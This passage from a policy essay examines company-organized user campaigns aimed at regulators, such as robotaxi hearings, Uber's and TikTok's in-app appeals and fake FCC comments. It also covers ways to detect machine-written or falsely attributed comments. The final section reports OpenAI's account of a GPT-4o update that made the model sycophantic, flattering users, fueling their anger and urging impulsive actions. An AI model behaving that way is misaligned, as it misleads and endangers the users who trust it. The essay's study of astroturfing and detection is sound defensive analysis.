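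Boston councilors objected to robotaxis before Waymo appealed to residents. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* reported that at a four-hour hearing in July 2025, Councilor Enrique Pepén said his main concern was job losses, and Councilor Julia Mejia declared "strong opposition" to driverless vehicles. Bloomberg News' *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Robotaxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reported that on the day of the October hearing, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Bostonians on X to call their councilmember and oppose what he called a ban. The council did not vote.

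Boston's drivers also organized. The Teamsters (2025), a union that represents many of them, described their coalition as the first mass mobilization against autonomous vehicles outside California. Petersen (2026) reported in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* that driver groups were testifying against robotaxis in nearby Cambridge a year later.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan on 19 February 2026. Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying, "It was clear that the support was not there." Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) attributed the reversal to pressure from lawmakers and labor. Waymo had allies in the state. City & State New York (2026) quoted business advocates who favored robotaxis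 and noted that Google belongs to one of their groups, the Partnership for New York City. But Waymo had no commercial service in the state, so it had no paying riders to call on. Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026) reports that Waymo's test of eight cars in New York City ended on 31 March, when the city let the permit lapse.

In Washington and Boston, one of politicians' main objections was the loss of driving jobs. Waymo's supporters wrote and spoke about safety and access, so even an official who believed them would have learned nothing about what happens to the drivers.

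### The robotaxi hearing in San Francisco

California's 2023 decision is closer to the Tesla case, because an agency was ruling on applications from particular companies. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether robotaxi companies may charge for rides, while the DMV decides whether their cars may drive at all. In San Francisco, Cruise could charge passengers only at night in certain areas, and Waymo could charge only when a driver was in the car. Both companies asked to charge all passengers at any hour.

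The companies had been gathering support for weeks. According to Cruise, more than 2,600 people signed a petition for the expansion, and the commission received over 100 favorable comments. Axios' *Disability advocates push for robotaxi expansion* (2023) reported that in July more than a dozen community groups published an open letter urging the commission to approve Waymo's permit "at the earliest possible opportunity". The signers included LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, whose chief executive told Axios that robotaxis could "transform lives".

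LightHouse was also a partner in a public education campaign led by Waymo. Waymo had announced the partnership on its website, so this was not astroturfing. But Axios' article did not mention the partnership, and a commissioner who read only the news coverage would have missed it. The announcement does not mention any payment. LightHouse also had its own reason to support robotaxis, because it has worked for blind people's independence since 1902.

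A member of another blind organization, the National Federation of the Blind of California, used its mailing list to ask others for supportive comments, "however brief", and gave them the number of the proceeding (*Advocacy Opportunity to Ride in Autonomous Vehicle in San Francisco August 10*, 2023). The subject line also advertised a ride on the day of the hearing. The ride was a small benefit and may have made the riders' testimony better informed, but the commission would still have had reason to ask who provided the ride.

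Local News Matters (2023) reported that supporters gathered on the commission's steps on 10 August in yellow shirts that read "Safer Roads for All", the name of a campaign by Waymo and its partners. Blind speakers told the commissioners that Uber drivers had turned them away because of their service dogs. Two union locals also supported the companies, and Mission Local (2023) reported that both had just signed labor agreements with Cruise. One represented electrical workers, who stood to gain jobs at the cars' charging sites. Many more unions opposed the expansion.

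Disabled people disagreed among themselves. Some feared that they would be unable to get help or leave the car if something went wrong. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (2023) urged the commission to put the applications aside. The people wearing yellow shirts may have been sincere, but they did not represent "the disability community" as a whole.

San Francisco officials opposed the expansion. The fire department had logged 55 incidents in which driverless cars got in its way, for example by moving abruptly near firefighters or blocking trucks inside their stations. The city's transportation agency had counted 85 incidents involving Waymo and 261 involving Cruise between April 2022 and April 2023. These counts do not give a rate without the distance each company drove that year. They were still a reason to examine the two applications separately, though several of the supporters'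 messages asked for both at once.

The commission approved both companies by 3 votes to 1 after more than six hours of comment. Opponents "appeared to have a slight edge" among the hundreds of speakers, according to The Verge's account in SiliconANGLE (2023), so the commissioners were not simply following the larger crowd. They concluded that the companies had met the regulatory requirements. Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed the technology could make roads safer. Reynolds had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021. He was legally free to vote, but his past job is another possible source of influence, unrelated to riders.

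Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma cast the only vote against approval. She wanted the companies to explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes, and proposed waiting until 1 November. According to California Globe, another commissioner, Darcie Houck, pointed out that the commission could limit the fleets or revoke the permits if there were more incidents. San Francisco later complained that the approval did not require Cruise to reduce these incidents or even to report them. Without required reports, the commission might not learn when to use those powers.

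A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash on 2 October, 53 days after the vote. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise never brought its driverless service back to San Francisco, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

This sequence doesn't show that the riders' campaign caused the crash or that the vote was unsound. Cruise could already give free rides at any hour, so the same car might have been on the same street even without the commission's approval. No one at the hearing could have foreseen the dragging, although the firefighters had described cars that behaved badly in unusual situations. If the commission had waited as Shiroma proposed, it would have voted after the crash, knowing much more about how Cruise dealt with regulators.

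At the same hearing, the commission also approved Waymo, which kept expanding. In June 2024 the leaders of 18 disability organizations wrote to the commission again to support a larger service (*Joint Comments in Support of Draft Resolution TL-19150*, 2024). In 2026 the commission let Waymo carry passengers in Sacramento and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*. The commission could not have told from riders' enthusiasm in 2023 which of the two companies would still be operating a year later.

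### Uber in New York and TikTok in Washington

In the other two cases, companies mobilized their users against legislation. Both put the request in an app that people already used every day, but the results were very different.

In July 2015, New York's city council was considering a bill to limit the growth of car services to 1% for at least a year while the city studied traffic, according to CBS News' *Uber App Debuts 'De Blasio' Feature To Rip Possible Vehicle Limits*. Uber added an option named after the mayor, Bill de Blasio, to its app. Riders who selected it saw an empty map and a 25-minute wait, then a request to sign a petition, according to *Uber trolls New York City mayor de Blasio app*. Uber told riders that this was what its service "will look like" if the bill passed, and asked them to email the mayor and council, The Washington Times (2015) reported.

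The simulation was misleading because the bill would have left in place the Uber cars already working in the city, about 20,000 according to Fortune (2015). According to Quartz, Uber calculated that under the bill it could add only 201 cars in the following year, fewer than were joining each week. Waits might well have grown if demand kept rising, but the empty map made it look to riders as if existing cars would disappear. An official who received the emails should have asked Uber what growth in demand it had assumed in its 25-minute estimate.

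The city dropped the bill within a week of the app's new feature. Uber agreed to take part in a traffic study, which the city planned to finish by November, NDTV reported. The emails were not the only pressure on the city. Uber had also bought television ads, mailed flyers attacking politicians who favored the cap, and offered free rides to a protest it had organized, and Governor Andrew Cuomo had sided with the company. Uber's victory lasted until August 2018, when the council passed a one-year freeze on most new licenses for for-hire cars.

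TikTok tried something similar in March 2024, when a House committee was about to vote on a bill that would bar the app from American app stores unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it. The evening before the vote, TikTok began warning users of a "total ban". It asked for their ZIP code and directed them to call their representative and "tell them to vote NO", according to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the bill's author, Mike Gallagher, objected to the word "ban" because ByteDance could sell the app instead. Some congressional offices shut off their phones.

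Accounts differ on whether users could close the message. A journalist at Intelligencer found that he had to press the call button or restart the app, while TikTok said anyone could swipe the message away, according to Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam*. If people had to press the button to get back to their videos, the number of calls partly reflects how TikTok designed the screen.

Members of Congress feared that a company under foreign control could influence Americans' politics through their phones. TikTok responded by getting a large number of Americans, many of them young, to take political action overnight. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0. Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the bill's sponsors, said most of TikTok's notifications had gone to children and the episode demonstrated exactly what worried him about the app, according to CBS News.

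Commentators said that TikTok's campaign had backfired. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* contrasted it with the 2012 protests against the copyright bill SOPA, which websites had planned for weeks and explained clearly. The evidence shows that TikTok's campaign failed, but there is weaker evidence that it backfired. Krishnamoorthi had supported the bill before the calls began, and the White House had already indicated that the president would sign it. The committee might have passed the bill unanimously even without the calls. Showing that the campaign backfired would require finding undecided members whom the calls turned against TikTok.

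### Why some campaigns succeed

*Grassroots for Hire* (2014), Edward Walker's study of campaign consultants, mainly explains how companies recruit. The more successful consultants in the study recruit people who have their own stake in the outcome, and Waymo did the same when it approached organizations for blind people. Recruiting this way makes the messages more sincere but less representative. The companies in San Francisco had reason to recruit people who needed rides, but not wheelchair users their cars could not carry.

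In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry ask which companies need their users' support, and study businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a company may start operating where the law is unclear, grow until a ban would anger too many people, and then mobilize its users. Uber took the last two steps in New York, where by 2015 its riders were defending a service they used every week.

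A company that needs approval before it launches can't first build a base of local users to mobilize. Self-driving companies have generally launched only where the rules clearly allow it, so in a new city Waymo must mobilize people who have mostly never ridden in its cars there. This may be why its appeals in Washington and Boston look weaker than Uber's. Tesla partly avoided the problem by selling software in Europe years before anyone could use it there, so it had paying customers with a complaint before it had permission. Regulators who want to prevent this could restrict advance sales of products that still need approval.

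In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen explain why politicians listen to such users. They argue that large platforms draw political power from consumers who depend on them and would resent losing the convenience. That power weakens when an event or argument makes people think as citizens rather than as consumers. TikTok's opponents had done this by making the issue one of national security, and the unions in Boston and Washington did something similar by focusing on jobs.

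The cases fit these accounts fairly well, and suggest that users' appeals need to address the objection officials hold. New York's council members worried about traffic, which they could weigh against longer waits for a car. Congress worried about TikTok's hold over its users, and every call from a user was further evidence of that hold. Uber also benefited from divisions among powerful politicians and from a study that gave the mayor a respectable way to back down. TikTok faced a bipartisan bill the morning after its appeal, and was offered no compromise.

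With so few cases, several explanations fit. TikTok's campaign differed from Uber's in its speed, TikTok's foreign ownership, the age of its users and the level of government it addressed, and nobody can say which difference mattered most. Uber's campaign counts as a success if judged in 2015, but perhaps as only a delay if judged in 2018. These campaigns are famous because they were large and public, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a company quietly asks 200 customers to write to an agency.

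The evidence is thinner still for approval decisions. Uber and TikTok were lobbying legislators, who may properly consider what voters want. In the San Francisco case, an agency had to apply requirements to two companies, and it approved both after a hearing in which their supporters were probably outnumbered. An official facing a campaign can therefore use these cases to work out where the messages came from, but not to predict how much they will affect the decision.

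## Checking whether the messages come from real people

As far as anyone knows, the Tesla owners and Waymo supporters who wrote to officials were real people. Officials cannot assume this, because an organizer can also send messages under invented names or in the names of real people without their knowledge. This happened on a large scale in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. Those rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery.

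### The net neutrality comments

Nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received about repealing net neutrality rules were fake, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Issues Report* (2021). The broadband industry paid for more than 8.5 million fake comments that supported repeal under real people's names. Another 9.3 million opposed repeal under invented identities, and a 19-year-old college student sent most of those with automated software.

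Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that an industry group called Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its share of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. According to internal documents, the organizers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, did much of the work. They were supposed to recruit supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes entries, but nearly all of them made up the responses.

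BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one chain of contracts. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, and the job passed through a second company to a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. It had actually copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records posted online, and about 100,000 more from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

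Subcontracting of this kind makes it hard to hold the sponsor responsible. The New York Attorney General criticized the campaign's organizers for ignoring red flags and hiding the industry's role, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that the companies had not broken New York law. Three lead generators agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in 2021, and three other companies agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000, as The Independent reported. Three of the firms had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns, and the Attorney General found fraud in nearly all of them, including over a million fake comments sent to other agencies.

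The Attorney General could read the companies' internal documents, but an agency usually has only the messages, which can mislead. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* (Weiss, 2019) put the number of comments in favor of net neutrality at about 5 million, which cannot be right if there were 9.3 million fakes on that side alone. Analysts could already see that most of the comments were copies, but they did not know who had sent them.

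### Finding letters that share a text

An official who receives thousands of letters can start by grouping those with nearly the same wording. Software ignores capitalization and punctuation and splits each letter into overlapping sequences of three words. To compare two letters, it counts the distinct sequences that appear in both and divides by the total number of distinct sequences in the two letters. Identical letters score 1, and letters with no sequence in common score 0.

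Suppose one owner writes, "Please approve the software now because it makes our roads safer." Another writes the same sentence with "soon" in place of "now". Each letter has 11 words and therefore nine three-word sequences. The changed word falls in three of them, so the letters share the other six. Together they contain 12 different sequences, so the score is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5.

Officials must choose the score at which two letters count as near-copies. If they choose 0.7, the two owners' letters fall short of it, though they clearly come from one template. In longer letters, each changed word lowers the score less. The form comments that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) set aside had a median length of 113 words. In a letter of that length, changing one word still leaves a score of 0.95, and the score falls below 0.7 only after seven well-spaced changes. Officials can lower the threshold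 for short letters, but they will then also group letters from strangers who happened to write "please approve the software".

Comparing 20,000 letters with one another means checking almost 200 million pairs. A shortcut called MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. The software assigns a random-looking number to every three-word sequence and keeps only the lowest number in each letter. The chance that two letters have the same lowest number equals their overlap score. After repeating this with, say, 100 different numberings, the software can group letters whose lowest numbers often match.

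Cruder methods can discard the comments an official most needs. *When Models Disagree* (2026) grouped comments whose first 500 characters were the same, and found that 475 of the 1,260 comments in one proceeding came from nine templates. It kept one comment from each group, which made sense for a study that needed a varied sample. A vehicle regulator that did the same could lose a comment from an owner who pasted in the company's letter and then added a paragraph about a junction where the car brakes for no reason. It is safer to remove the shared text from each letter and read what is left.

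Some templates swap synonyms automatically. Weiss describes a sentence built from eight parts, each with three interchangeable phrases, so that it can begin "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to". This yields 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. The phrases came from a real campaign that accounted for 1.3 million of the FCC comments. Two versions drawn at random have only about a third of their phrases in common, so their overlap score is low. But if an analyst lines up a few hundred of them, the same three phrases keep appearing in each position, a pattern that people writing independently do not produce, even when they share an opinion.

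Other software compares meaning instead of wording, which catches more reworded copies but produces more false matches. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of copied posts on Indian Twitter, found that some methods grouped posts that shared only a subject. This would be a serious mistake in an approval decision. If 500 owners separately describe the same braking fault, their letters will resemble one another because the fault is real. Officials who use such software therefore have to read the matched letters before treating them as copies.

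Small errors in messages are sometimes more revealing than any score. In emails published by South Coast AQMD (2025), the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area, one message about a proposed rule has a fragment of computer code in place of each "&" in its subject line. An email sent under another name arrived the next day with the same subject line, the same code and the same opening words. Two people are unlikely to make that error independently, so the same software probably prepared both emails, but the error doesn't show whether the two people agreed to send them.

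### Timing, technical origin and linked senders

An agency's mail server records when each message arrived and which network address sent it, and the timing can reveal coordination. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) describes nine fake Twitter accounts that sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts election. Each account posted every 80 seconds on average, which nine unconnected voters would not do.

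A burst of messages is weaker evidence of fake senders when each person sends only one. Real people can produce a burst by opening the same email at about the same time, as Waymo's supporters in Washington reportedly did. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also warns that viral trends can make people act alike at the same time without anyone manipulating them. Messages that arrive at perfectly even intervals or in alphabetical order by surname are more suspicious because they suggest a program is working through a list.

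Network addresses have a similar weakness. When Weiss sent machine-written comments to a federal website as a test, the site eventually blocked one of the addresses he used but kept accepting comments from the others, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019). Anyone who can rent a few more addresses can get around such a block. Honest people may also share an address because they work in the same office or used the same advocacy website.

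Investigators can also look for senders who repeatedly appear together. Two accounts may post the same thing once by coincidence, but they are unlikely to do so twenty times. Most users write to a regulator only once, so an agency has to compare its list of names with those from earlier proceedings, including other agencies' if the law allows. In the FCC case, this could have exposed the 100,000 names that the advertising firm used a second time. It would not have exposed the names from the data breach, which belonged to real people with no history of commenting.

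### Asking the named senders

The most direct check is to contact some of the people named on the messages. Suppose an agency has 20,000 messages, each under a different name. It picks 400 at random and asks the people named on them whether they sent the message or allowed someone to send it for them. One hundred reply, and 12 say no.

Of the 100 people who replied, 12 deny sending the message. If they were a random sample of all the senders, the estimate would be 2,400 false messages out of 20,000. Chance alone could make that estimate misleading, because the sample is small. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 20%, or from 1,400 to 4,000 messages.

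But the people who replied chose to answer, so they are not a random sample. The share of false messages among the 400 could be anywhere from 3% (12 messages), if all 300 people who did not reply were genuine senders, to 78% (312 messages), if none were. These bounds cover only the 400 people contacted, so the range for all 20,000 is slightly wider.

Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to say which is closer. The 12% figure could be too high, because people who discover their name on a letter they didn't send have a reason to reply, while those who remember clicking "send" may not bother. It could also be too low, because invented people cannot reply at all.

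The agency gains little by writing to more people if most of them ignore it. If it contacted 4,000 people and got the same pattern of replies, the interval around 12% would shrink to about two percentage points on either side, but the bounds would still be 3% and 78%. Following up with the original 400 by post and telephone is a better use of staff. If that raised the number of replies to 320, including 40 denials, the bounds would narrow to 10% and 30%.

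Using a second channel also guards against an organizer who made up the email addresses and could therefore receive the agency's question and answer yes. Denials can be mistaken too, since people forget what they agreed to on a website, so the agency should enclose a copy of the message. It should also check which batch each denial came from. An overall denial rate of 12% could result from confusion among unrelated people, or from one subcontractor inventing everything it delivered while the others did honest work, as the FCC case suggests is possible. If all 12 denials came from one batch, the agency should sample that batch separately.

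### Early tests of machine-written comments

Farrell and Schneier observe in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that the 2017 fraud came to light because it was relatively crude. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner make a similar point in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, noting that seven texts made up 38% of submissions. A language model removes that clue, because it can write a different letter for every name.

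Weiss tested this in October 2019, after Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid program, which provides health insurance for people with low incomes. Officials had to rule on a single application, so this was closer to an approval decision than the FCC's repeal was. Weiss adapted GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using comments from earlier proceedings, and wrote a program to submit the comments it generated. Over four days the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 that the website received. Many discussed the plan's effects on coverage and cost, and some described invented personal experiences. Weiss then withdrew all 1,001 comments.

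Weiss recruited 108 people online, trained them on easier examples, and asked them to sort comments into human and machine. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. Agency staff might do somewhat better because they know the subject and can see when and from where a comment arrived. But the machine comments came from the smallest version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model a campaign would use today.

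In 2020, Kreps and Kriner ran an experiment on state legislators. Students wrote letters for and against conservative positions on six issues, including gun control, taxes and education. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3 as examples and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students'. The gap was about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and not significant on the other three issues.

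The experiment shows that legislators' offices treated the AI-written letters and the students' letters almost alike. A reply does not prove that a legislator believed the letter, since an office may answer everyone politely. The students' letters were also written on request, so the experiment compared two kinds of artificial mail. One legislator did notice a letter from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, but newer models seldom make that kind of mistake.

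### The campaign against Southern California's gas-appliance rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast air district voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

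The district's staff had reasons to be suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule the district itself had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address. Staff examined the emails' language and technical data, then contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them.

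Three of the five people who replied denied sending the messages, which is 60%, but with so few replies, the range allowing for chance alone is about 23% to 88%. If the messages from the 167 people who did not reply were all genuine, fewer than 2% of the 172 messages would be false, and if they were all fake, almost 99% would be. The district was right to say that it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch. But the three denials show that some people's names were on letters they did not recognize, which is reason enough to investigate further.

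The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker than the headlines suggest. The *Times* acknowledged that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, though the company offers clients tools that personalize letters with it. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* notes that the district did not reach a definite finding either. Knowing whether AI wrote a letter would not show whether the person named on it agreed to send it.

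Clevinger said the company had approached more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages. If each respondent sent one message, about 4% of those approached responded. The district could test this account by asking for the invitations, replies and records of consent, then checking a sample with the people named in them. It should not rely on the company's records alone, because the advertising firm in the FCC case fabricated its records of consent.

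The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Klink boasted that they "made a massive difference", and people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But consultants have an interest in claiming credit, and the board was under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost.

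A similar dispute arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators had their own rule on gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that a software company sent at least 85 of the letters they received about it. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Lobbying disclosures showed that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council was campaigning against the rule, but not what the money was for. These public records revealed more about who was behind the letters than their text could have. The regulators' staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

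### How reliable AI detectors are

Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that software could identify machine-written text with an accuracy close to 90%. Even that would not be good enough to sort an agency's mail. Suppose a model wrote 2,000 of 20,000 letters and the software classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would flag 1,800 of the model's letters, but also 1,800 of the 18,000 that people wrote. An official who discarded every flagged letter would therefore throw out as many letters from people as from the model.

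Recent research gives little reason to expect even 90% in practice. *When Detection Fails* (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts with various language models, some of them further trained on people's writing. Detection became much less reliable when the detector's builders had no access to the model that wrote the posts. An agency would lack that access, because a campaign has no reason to share its model. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns on the messaging service Telegram, adds that detectors judge one message at a time and are unreliable on short texts in several languages. Letters from car owners are often short, and European regulators receive them in many languages.

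*TeleTwin* points out that a model can give every sender a different paraphrase or translation, which defeats searches for shared word sequences. Timing, sending addresses and recycled names are harder to disguise this way because they do not depend on the wording.

A detector's error rate on social media posts may not hold for letters to a regulator. Before using a detector, an agency could test it on 1,000 letters from before 2020. Almost none of these could have been written by a machine, so nearly every letter it flags would be a false alarm. If it flags 80, the agency can expect it to wrongly flag about 8% of letters written by people, and perhaps more now that people have begun to pick up chatbots' phrases.

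### Real users with borrowed words

All of these methods check for fakery in the wording or the sender, so they would miss a campaign in which a company mobilizes its actual customers. Tesla came up with the campaign to write to regulators, but every owner who took part could have confirmed their letter, and their names would have matched Tesla's sales records.

Organizers can also use AI to find supporters instead of inventing them. Sledge (2026) reported in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that when residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, turned against Flock, a surveillance-camera company, it got help from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group that uses AI to rally public support. Critics accuse the group of astroturfing. If the residents it recruits are real and willing, a detector will find nothing wrong with their letters, and the accusation depends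 on whether the group disclosed who was behind it.

Honest people often fail tests of originality. Someone who agrees with a company's letter may see no point in rewriting it. A Dutch driver who reads little English may ask a chatbot to turn rough notes into a formal complaint, and a person with a disability that makes typing painful may dictate two sentences and have the software write the rest. Their letters may look artificial, even though the experiences in them are their own. Fake letters can also pass these tests, because a campaign can pay someone to write 50 original letters from customers who do not exist.

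It is difficult to write a rule that separates messages from real people from those generated by AI. SB 1159, a bill introduced in California in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and would specify that AI systems are not members of the public, according to Planning Magazine. That is easy to apply to a program that comments on its own, but it is much less clear how an agency should treat a letter that a program wrote at a resident's request and the resident then read and sent. In Britain, one service lets a person register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review, so the objection comes from a real person who may never have heard of most of the projects.

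Stricter identity checks would also discourage some real people from sending messages. Asking for a postcode is a small burden, but asking for a passport would deter people who worry about their privacy, and those with the least at stake would drop out first. Customers whom a company has helped through the process would be more likely to persist than people who might be hit by its cars.

How thoroughly an official should check a message depends on how they plan to use it. If a letter describes a junction where the car brakes for no reason, the testers can drive there, so it doesn't matter whether the writer gave a false name. If a letter says only that its author owns the car and wants the software, the letter is worthless if the name is false. A person's account of their own life falls between these two cases. In the seizure-wristband example, the agency did not need to verify all 200 people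 who said they lived alone, because it asked epilepsy clinics whether such patients were common.

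## Weighing what users' testimony can show

Even a sincere letter from a real customer may mix good evidence with bad. A Tesla owner might write that the software makes a long commute less tiring, that this is worth a slightly higher risk of a scraped bumper, that the car brakes for no reason at a certain junction, and that it is safer than a human driver. The owner knows the first three from experience or can decide them personally. The fourth is a claim about crashes, and most owners who make it have never had a crash with the software on.

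### What users know and what they cannot see

Owners are the best source on what the software does for them. They also know how they use it, which may differ from what the maker intended. Some may switch it off in town, and others may look at their phones while it steers. They can decide which risks to take themselves, provided somebody has told them how large those risks are.

Comparisons are harder to establish from users' testimony. A car owner can say that driving software feels smoother than their own driving, but finding out whether it crashes less often requires comparing it with the same model of car, driven by hand on similar roads, over far more driving than any one person does.

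Owners also cannot accept a risk on behalf of people outside the car. Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025* counted 759 people killed, of whom 281 were cyclists and 228 were in passenger cars. Car occupants, the group that includes owners, were only 30% of the dead. Cyclists who have noticed Teslas passing too close are witnesses too, but carmakers have no mailing list of cyclists to mobilize.

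### Who writes and who stays silent

Satisfied customers are the most likely to write when a company asks. Suppose 10,000 people have bought a product and half are unhappy with it. If one in ten satisfied buyers and one in a hundred unhappy buyers write to the regulator, it receives 500 favorable letters and 50 unfavorable ones, so about 91% are favorable. If 9,000 of the buyers had been satisfied, the same response rates would have made about 99% of the letters favorable. The regulator sees overwhelming approval in both cases, and a small change in who writes could account for the difference.

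Some people never write to the regulator. A driver frightened by the software in its first week may cancel the subscription and leave the mailing list. A lawyer may advise a seriously injured person to stay silent, and people who were killed cannot write. The responses can also be skewed against a product, as when a company withdraws something and only angry users respond. An official can correct for some of this by getting a list of everyone who has ever had the product, including those who gave it up, and questioning a random sample of them.

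### How little a clean record proves about rare harms

In June 2026 RDW announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the software had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 km per car, so an owner who vouched for the software's safety then typically had only hours of experience with it.

RDW does not define "relevant" in its statement. The Star's *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) paraphrased the phrase as "without any serious incidents", which may be what RDW meant. RDW probably did not mean that there were no collisions, because Tesla had recently reported three in 7 million km of Dutch driving off the highway (Alvarez, *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, 2026). Anyone relying on the figure should ask RDW which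 events it counts, who reports them, and whether the software was switched on for the whole distance.

Assume that it was, and that any death would have counted as relevant, so no deaths occurred. The true death rate could still be high. If deaths happen independently at a rate of *r* per kilometer, the probability of none in *n* kilometers is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%, which happens when *rn* is about 3. With *n* at 24 million, *r* is about 3 ÷ 24,000,000, or 125 deaths per billion km.

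The actual rate on Dutch roads is about 5 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometers. CEIC's *Netherlands Road Traffic and Road Accident Fatalities*, which republishes OECD data, gives 4.94 for 2023. It labels the figure as deaths per million vehicle-kilometers, but the unit must be a billion. The *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, gives a range of 1.9 to 7.8 deaths per billion for the 22 countries with data, with the Netherlands near the middle. The clean record therefore rules out only death rates more than about 25 times the national average.

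Average Dutch traffic would cause about 0.12 deaths in 24 million km, so the chance of no deaths over that distance would be 89%. The chance would be 79% with software that doubled the risk and 94% with software that halved it. A record of no deaths therefore favors the safer software over the more dangerous one by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Forty thousand sincere letters from the drivers who covered that distance, all reporting no deaths, would add nothing to this evidence because they would describe the same 24 million km.

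The upper limit would fall to the national average only after about 600 million km without a death. Driving that far would take about four and a half years at the pace of the first two months, or less if the fleet grows. Average traffic would cause about three deaths over that distance, so the software would probably have to be much safer than average to cause none.

Like the American average in Tesla's slide presentation, the Dutch average is a lenient standard for a new car. It also includes cyclists' deaths but not the distance they ride. Before the approval, RDW made a fairer comparison between test cars running the software and recent Teslas without it. If those recent Teslas have a lower death rate than the average vehicle, showing that the software matches them would take an even longer clean record. RDW stresses that the driver must stay in control, so the record reflects the driver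 and the software together and does not show what the software would have done if nobody had intervened.

Regulators face the same statistical limit. RDW's assessment used data from 1.8 million km driven with the software in Europe. Even if nobody died over that distance, the data could not rule out a rate as high as about 1,700 deaths per billion km. That is why RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs, and why Tesla offered surrogate measures such as hard braking. Users can help with this kind of evidence because frightening moments are far more common than deaths.

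### When users like what makes a system unsafe

Users of driver assistance may fail to notice a danger because it is rare, while chatbot users may meet the danger every day and enjoy it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. In April 2025 an update made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

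OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them on several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

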